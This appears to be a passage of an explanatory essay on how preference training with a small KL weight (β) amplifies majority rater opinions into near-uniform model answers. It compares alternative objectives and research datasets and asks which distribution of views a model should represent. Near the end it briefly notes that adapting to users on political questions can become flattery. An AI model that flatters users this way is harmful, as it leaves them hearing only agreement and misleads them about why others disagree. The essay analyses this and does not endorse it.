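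Optimization could greatly amplify even this small bias. If the reference model hedges in half its replies and the reward model accurately reflects a 52–55% preference for unhedged text, training at β = 0.1 reduces hedging to 14–28% of replies.

Zhou and colleagues also found that the base and supervised versions of GPT-3 used more hedges than claims of certainty, while the RLHF version did the opposite. The supervised version, text-davinci-002, was fine-tuned on samples that raters had scored highly. If those raters disliked hedging, this fine-tuning wasn't enough to reverse the pattern.

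The raters may also have been reacting to mistakes. In the exam test, hedged answers were right 32% of the time, compared with 53% for answers that expressed certainty. If hedged replies in the preference data were also wrong more often, a rater who cared only about accuracy would reject more of them. Counting phrases in chosen and rejected texts can't distinguish a dislike of hedging from a dislike of errors.

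### What a recorded choice leaves out

Comparisons can also fail to capture how sure the raters are. Suppose 100 raters compare a reply in favor of closing the city centre (A) with a reply against it (B). Sixty choose A and 40 choose B, but each rater is only 55% sure that their choice is the better reply. Their average confidence that A is better is 51% (0.6 × 55% + 0.4 × 45%). If the form records only their choices, the developer sees only that 60% chose A.

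The table compares these raters with two other pools that make the same choices. The last two columns show the trained model's share for A when the developer fits the rewards to the choices and when the developer fits them to the average confidence. Both columns are for β = 0.1 and an even reference model.

| How sure the raters are | Choices for A | Average confidence in A | Model's share, fitted to choices | Model's share, fitted to confidence |
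|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is 55% sure | 60% | 51% | 98% | 60% |
| Everyone is 95% sure | 60% | 59% | 98% | 97% |
| A's supporters are 55% sure, B's are 95% sure | 60% | 35% | 98% | 0.2% |

Standard reward-model training uses only which reply won, so it gives the same result for all three pools. For the hesitant raters in the first row, recording only their choices raises the figure from 51% to 60%, and optimization then raises it to 98%.

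Developers who record raters' confidence still have to decide whose views should count. In the last row, 40 convinced raters outweigh 60 hesitant ones, and the model almost always gives the answer the minority prefers. A developer might reasonably prefer to give each rater equal weight. A small β also still has its sharpening effect when the rewards are fitted to confidence, as the second row shows.

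Choices preserve some information about conviction if hesitant raters are inconsistent. A 60% win rate for A could come from raters who all waver and each choose A 60% of the time, or from raters with firm views, 60% of whom prefer A. Asking everyone the same question again would help tell these cases apart. Wavering raters who chose independently each time would repeat their first choice only 52% of the time, while firm raters would almost always repeat theirs.

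A graded scale, from "slightly better" to "much better", would record the strength of a preference more directly. The developer would still have to decide how much more weight to give "much better" than "slightly better", and two raters with equally strong preferences may choose different grades. Processing can also remove detail from the grades, as it did with most of the detail in those that Bai and colleagues collected. And a grade, like a choice, may reflect the quality of the writing rather than the rater's opinion.

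### Contested questions have no accuracy to match

Calibration error can't measure whether a model is too sure that a city should close its centre to cars, because the question has no correct answer. The benchmark has to be the raters' views, including how the raters divide and how strongly they hold their opinions.

Overconfidence on exams is weak evidence about either, because training on correct answers alone can cause it. A model could also be overconfident about trivia and noncommittal about politics, since some developers ask their assistants to stay neutral on contentious issues.

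No one seems to have compared how sure a model's replies sound on contested questions with how sure the people who rated its training data were. Researchers could ask raters to write down their opinions and state how sure they are from 0 to 100. Other readers, not told who wrote what, would then read the raters' answers and the model's replies and estimate how sure each writer was. They need to judge the raters' answers too, because readers may see more certainty in a text than its writer felt. If the raters' answers seemed 60% sure on average and the model's replies to the same questions seemed 90% sure, the model would sound surer than its raters, even if it took each side as often as they did.

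## Would more raters or a different objective preserve disagreement?

A more representative pool of raters reduces skew, and an objective that reproduces the pool's split reduces amplification. Neither replaces the other.

Suppose again that 55% of the public and 70% of the original pool favor closing the city centre to cars. The table shows how often the trained model would favor closure if the reference model is evenly split.

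| Pool of raters | Standard objective, β = 0.1 | Objective that matches the pool |
|---|---|---|
| Original pool, 70% in favor | 99.98% | 70% |
| Representative pool, 55% in favor | 88% | 55% |

Recruiting a perfectly representative pool therefore still leaves the model 33 points above the public.

A larger pool makes it more likely that training favors the side most of the public favors. Random pools of 40 from this public would often lack a majority for closure, while pools of 4,000 almost never would. But if every company recruited 4,000 representative raters and kept the standard objective, all their models would favor closure about 88% of the time. With small pools, a few companies' models would have leaned the other way, so better recruitment could make models across the market more uniform.

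### Two broader collections of ratings

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) contains about 8,000 conversations between 21 language models and 1,500 people from 75 countries. The participants included samples chosen to reflect the populations of Britain and the United States. They first described themselves and what they wanted from a model. In each conversation, they wrote an opening message, saw replies from up to four models, and scored them from 1 to 100.

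PRISM links every score to the person who gave it, so researchers can see whose preferences a model follows. But participants wrote their own messages, so few people judged the same reply, and the data can't show how 1,500 people would divide on one question. Elle and Karouzos et al. both used PRISM to test existing models, so their results don't show what training on it would change.

Community Alignment is a larger dataset, with nearly 200,000 comparisons by people in five countries. *Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which introduced it, also surveyed 15,000 people in those countries and found that their preferences varied much more than the replies of 21 language models did. The models' lack of variety is a problem for collecting ratings as well as for users, because raters can only choose among the replies they see. If a model takes one side 95% of the time, four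 independently sampled replies will include both sides only about 19% of the time. The rest of the time, even a perfectly representative pool of raters cannot show that it disagrees.

The researchers therefore prompted a model to write sets of replies that differed from each other. Standard training methods learned the differences between people's preferences significantly better from these sets. This improves the data but doesn't change the exponent 1/β.

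### Matching the pool's split

The objective proposed by Xiao and colleagues, called preference matching, drops the KL penalty and rewards entropy instead. Training maximizes

average of [ r(x, y) − ln π(y | x) ]

At the optimum, each reply's probability is proportional to e^r. With two possible replies, these probabilities exactly match the split that the reward model predicts among raters, regardless of which reply the reference model favors. There is no β to set. They prove that no other term of this kind has the same effect, apart from additions that don't affect training.

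In practice, this version produced text that didn't read naturally. Perplexity, roughly the number of words a model is choosing between at each step, was 2,344 for OPT-1.3B, a small open model from Meta, compared with about 7 after standard RLHF. For Llama-2-7B, it rose only from 5.48 to 7.15. Xiao and colleagues suspect the cause is the enormous number of possible replies, nearly all of them meaningless. The entropy term favors spreading probability over all of them, and the reward model may not score meaningless text reliably. The KL penalty normally keeps such text rare.

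Their solution was to apply the entropy term only to replies that the reference model considers reasonably likely, and to keep the standard penalty for the rest. This restores fluency but gives the reference model back some of its influence. If that model hardly ever expresses a minority view, replies expressing it may be too unlikely to receive the entropy term.

To test this conditional version, they sampled two replies to each prompt and compared the relative probabilities that the trained model and the reward model gave them. On Llama-2-7B, the average divergence, which is zero for a perfect match, fell from 2.23 under standard RLHF to 1.57 under the conditional version. On OPT-1.3B, it fell from 1.16 to 0.68.

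The improvements were sizable, but the match was still poor. A model would also have a divergence of about 1.57 if it always gave the same reply and the reward model assigned that reply a probability of only 21%. The advantage on Llama was smaller when the researchers scaled the rewards up tenfold, with a best result of 1.33 against 1.53 for standard RLHF.

The setting that gave 1.57 also had side effects. Perplexity rose from 4.82 to 5.64, and the average length of replies more than doubled, from 108 to 254 tokens (words or parts of words). The reported entropy fell from 1.05 to 0.79, although the method is supposed to raise it. That figure is probably an average per token, in which case the longer replies could still have more entropy in total. The experiment also compared the language model with a reward model, not with people's opinions.

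### Separating variety from the reference model

Slocum and colleagues keep the reference model but weight the two parts of the KL penalty separately. In their method, Soft Preference Learning, β applies only to the pull towards the reference model, and α to the reward for entropy. In the two-answer case, the optimum is

odds after training = (reference model's odds)^(β/α) × (pool's odds)^(1/α)

Setting α equal to β gives standard RLHF or DPO. Setting α to 1 reproduces the pool's split if the reference model favors neither side, and β can still be small, which matters when the reference model does favor one side. Suppose the reference model favors closure 90% of the time and the pool does 55% of the time. Standard training at β = 1 produces a model that favors closure 92% of the time, while α = 1 and β = 0.1 reduce that to 60%.

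The table shows what different values of α would do to a majority when β = 0.1 and the reference model is even.

| α divided by β | 55% majority becomes | 80% majority becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (standard training) | 88% | 99.9999% |
| 1.2 | 84% | 99.999% |
| 2 | 73% | 99.9% |
| 10 | 55% | 80% |

In the main test of variety, the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, then sampled 16 replies to each of 500 prompts. They paired three measures of variety with three of quality. In all nine pairings, Soft Preference Learning gave a better trade-off between variety and quality than DPO with a raised temperature. In six of them, it also beat DPO combined with other sampling techniques.

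In the paper's sample two-sentence stories about a doctor and a relative, the DPO model kept reusing the same name for the doctor. Raising the temperature to 1.4 produced new names but also fragments of computer code. Soft Preference Learning with a ratio of 2 varied the names, and the stories mostly stayed readable.

A second experiment gave models up to 128 attempts at each mathematics problem. On the hardest school-level problems, the chance of at least one correct answer was 49% for DPO, 54% for DPO at a slightly higher temperature and 58% for Soft Preference Learning with a ratio of 1.1. At a ratio of 1.2, it fell to 43%. On the easy problems, 34% of first attempts were correct with DPO, compared with 24% for Soft Preference Learning at a ratio of 1.1.

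A user normally reads only the first attempt, so this loss of accuracy matters more in ordinary use than the gain over 128 attempts. It is also large compared with the benefit for minority views, since in theory a ratio of 1.1 lowers the model's share for a 55% majority only from 88% to 86%. The experiments used one setting for every prompt, though arithmetic and politics could have different settings.

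The calibration results were more favorable. On MMLU and TruthfulQA, the DPO model was less well calibrated than the supervised model it started from. Raising the ratio reduced the calibration error below the supervised model's, with similar accuracy. This supports the idea that sharpening causes some of the overconfidence that follows preference optimization.

The researchers also sampled 32 replies to each of 60 statements from the Political Compass Test, and GPT-4o mini rated how far each reply agreed with the statement. A ratio of 2 produced more varied positions than standard DPO. DPO at a temperature of 1.4 produced about as much variety but less coherent text. The researchers did not compare the spread of positions with that in any group of people, so the added variety could be too little, too much or on the wrong questions.

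### Disagreement, mistakes and weak reward models

An objective that matches the rater pool also keeps the mistakes that sharpening would have reduced. Xiao and colleagues say they need the match only for prompts with no single correct answer, so someone has to sort the prompts. That sorting is contentious because some people think a question about vaccines or biblical history has a known answer, while others consider it a matter of opinion.

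A more immediate difficulty is that these methods match the reward model's estimate of the split, which can be inaccurate. In the experiments by Dierking and colleagues, reward models trained on labels split 75 to 25 typically implied a preference of only 53%. A language model that matched them perfectly would be almost evenly divided, greatly understating the majority.

Exact matching would also misrepresent near-unanimous preferences. The reward model that Zhang and colleagues trained on every vote implied an average preference of only 67% for the majority's choice in pairs where no rater opposed it. Under exact matching, the reply that no rater preferred would then receive about a third of the probability shared between the two. Standard training at β = 0.1 would cut that share to about one in 1,200. Until reward models can distinguish unanimous pools from divided ones, developers may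 therefore have a practical reason to sharpen the output distribution, even if they want to represent disagreement.

### Setting the mix directly

Another approach is stance-distribution matching, which Dierking and colleagues propose. The developer specifies how often each perspective on a subject should appear, and training adds a penalty for departing from that mix. In theory, this changes only the frequency of each perspective. Among replies that favor closure, for example, the relative probabilities stay as standard RLHF would have set them, so good arguments still displace bad ones.

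The penalty can be strong enough to keep a slim majority's view from dominating the model's replies. Suppose the target is the pool's 55%, the penalty has a weight of 1, the reference model favors each side equally and all replies on the same side earn the same reward. At β = 0.1, the model favors closure 59% of the time, compared with 88% under the standard objective. The figure never exceeds 60%, however small β becomes. For an 80% majority with a matching target, the limit is 94%. The amplification ratio can't rise above 2 in either case, but under the standard objective it grows without limit as β shrinks.

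The target doesn't have to come from the raters, so it can also correct for skew in their views. A developer could take the 55% from a public poll even if 70% of the raters favored closure. This requires a trustworthy poll on every subject, or a policy for subjects without one.

Two preliminary runs tested the method on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. In each run, a reward model pushed replies toward one side of a cultural dimension, while the target applied to a different dimension. GPT-5.6-Luna rated the replies on a seven-point scale from one side of a dimension to the other.

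In the run with a target for attitudes to hierarchy, the divergence from the target fell from 0.58 to 0.24. But the probability of the rewarded side on the other dimension rose from 43% to 97%, so protecting one subject did not protect the other. In the run with a target for individualism, the divergence fell from 1.12 to 0.67, mainly because neutral replies dropped from 24% to 14% of the total. This counted as an improvement because the researchers' target gave neutral replies no weight, but a developer who valued balanced answers would have considered it a failure.

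The implementation also differs from the theory by pooling the ratings of all replies about a dimension instead of matching the target on each question. This affects amplification because a model could satisfy a 50/50 target by always deferring to authority on questions about work and never on questions about family. Dierking and colleagues argue that a pooled target is more natural because the model doesn't have to change its position when someone repeats a question. But someone who asked only about work would still get only replies that defer to authority.

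A language model also has to recognize the perspectives in a reply, which is hard to do reliably. *PERSPECTRA* (Nie, Omoomi and colleagues, 2026) tests this using 762 opinions on 100 controversial topics, with each opinion expanded into longer arguments in the style of Reddit comments. When these opinions were combined in a paragraph, models tended to overestimate how many distinct ones it contained. They also misread concessions, in which a writer grants an opposing point before rejecting it. A model judge with these weaknesses might count a one-sided reply as balanced because it briefly acknowledges the other side.

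### Changing the comparisons or using several reward models

Developers can also keep the standard DPO objective and change which replies it compares. In *Diverse Preference Optimization*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) sample many replies to a prompt, score them for quality, and train the model to prefer the rarest good reply to the most typical bad one.

They tested this on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, which named more than 10% of its invented people Astrid. The method produced up to 45.6% more variety in names, birthplaces and occupations than DPO when both were trained on fresh replies from the current model. It also increased variety by 74.6% in a story-writing task, with similar quality. The method may suit fiction better than politics, because a rare reply doesn't necessarily express a view that many people hold. If 45% of people oppose closing the centre and 0.1% want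 to replace it with a lake, a method that favors rarity does not favor the larger group's view.

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) replaces the single reward model with a collection. For every pair of replies, the share of reward models that favor one reply should equal the share of raters who prefer it. If 55% of raters prefer the reply that supports closure, so should 11 of 20 reward models. Each reward model then trains its own language model. The company could pick one of the 20 language models at random for each conversation. Users would then hear support for closure about 55% of the time, even if each model always took the same side.

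This arrangement makes amplification within each model mostly harmless. It doesn't require knowing which rater gave which vote, but it does require an estimate of how raters divide on each comparison, which a single label doesn't provide. The paper proves that a small collection can represent a varied pool accurately, and its experiments show improved calibration. However, training and running several language models would cost more than one, and a user who returned the next day might get a model with different views.

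*Spectrum Tuning* (2025) uses supervised fine-tuning on more than 90 tasks in which many answers are valid or the right answer depends on whom the model is imitating. Some tasks show the model a few of a person's answers and ask it to predict the next. On unfamiliar datasets, the tuned models often matched a target distribution better than both the base models and the usual instruction-tuned versions. This is evidence that post-training can preserve the ability to represent a range of views. The prompt still has to indicate which range is wanted, so the results don't show much about how the model answers a neutral question about the city centre.

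### What should the answers represent?

Even a method that worked perfectly would leave open which distribution to aim for, or whether to aim for one at all. The case for matching public opinion is strongest when considering all of a model's users together. Slocum and colleagues imagine a survey on the best way to reduce income inequality, in which a higher minimum wage gets 55%, education and job training 20%, a universal basic income 15% and lower taxes on the wealthy 10%. If a million people asked a model that matched these shares, about 100,000 would hear the case for lower taxes. If the model instead went through standard training at β = 0.1, starting from a reference model that gave all four answers equal probability, it would answer with the minimum wage over 99.99% of the time, and probably nobody would hear the case for lower taxes.

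Matching is harder to defend for the individual user. Someone who asks once gets one policy, as if from a randomly chosen member of the public, so two people with the same problem may receive opposite advice for no reason connected to their circumstances. A single reply also doesn't show that other people disagree. Xiao and colleagues give the example of a restaurant chain deciding between a vegan dish and a spicy meat dish, where the choice may depend on whether customers split 90 to 10 or 20 to 80. A matched model would imitate one customer's order, which is of little use to a chain that needs those percentages.

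Public opinion is also open to objections as a standard. A view's popularity doesn't make it true or decent, and if 2% of people endorse something cruel, a model matched to public opinion would endorse it in 20,000 of a million replies. Publics also differ. Americans and Russians divide very differently over whether a strong economy matters more than a good democracy, so no single default can match both. The match would also be fragile, because even if a developer trained a model to favor closure exactly 55% of the time, any user who set the temperature to zero would get the majority's answer every time.

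Presenting several views in one reply avoids leaving the user's answer to chance. On income inequality, the model could describe all four policies and report how many people support each. But if each policy got equal space, a view held by a tenth of the public would take up a quarter of the reply. Dividing the space by level of support might leave too little room to explain the least popular policy. Another problem is that many people asking for advice want a recommendation rather than a summary of different views.

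Adapting to the user works well when the user's preference is clear. Dierking and colleagues give the example of an assistant that suggests recipes with animal products until it learns that the user is vegan. On political questions, adaptation can become flattery, and a user who hears only agreement may never learn why others disagree. Adaptation also doesn't help someone who hasn't expressed a preference. Verbalized sampling has the same limitation, because the user has to know to ask for it.

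Giving groups equal weight regardless of their size, as MaxMin-RLHF does, would protect small minorities better than matching the population's shares.

The remaining option is to keep one dependable default. This is clearly right for questions about a drug dose or the capital of France. It also has advantages on contested questions, because people can predict what the model will do, test whether it does so, and object if they think the default is wrong. Dierking and colleagues accept a narrow default as a starting point as long as users can override it, and their experiments suggest that developers can restore users' ability to override it without changing the default itself.

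Arguments for having a single default don't justify the particular default that amplification produces. A company might decide, for reasons it can publish, that its assistant should always set out both sides of a dispute about traffic, or even that it should recommend closure. But nobody has made that decision if the assistant recommends closure 88% of the time because 55% of the raters did and an engineer set β to 0.1.
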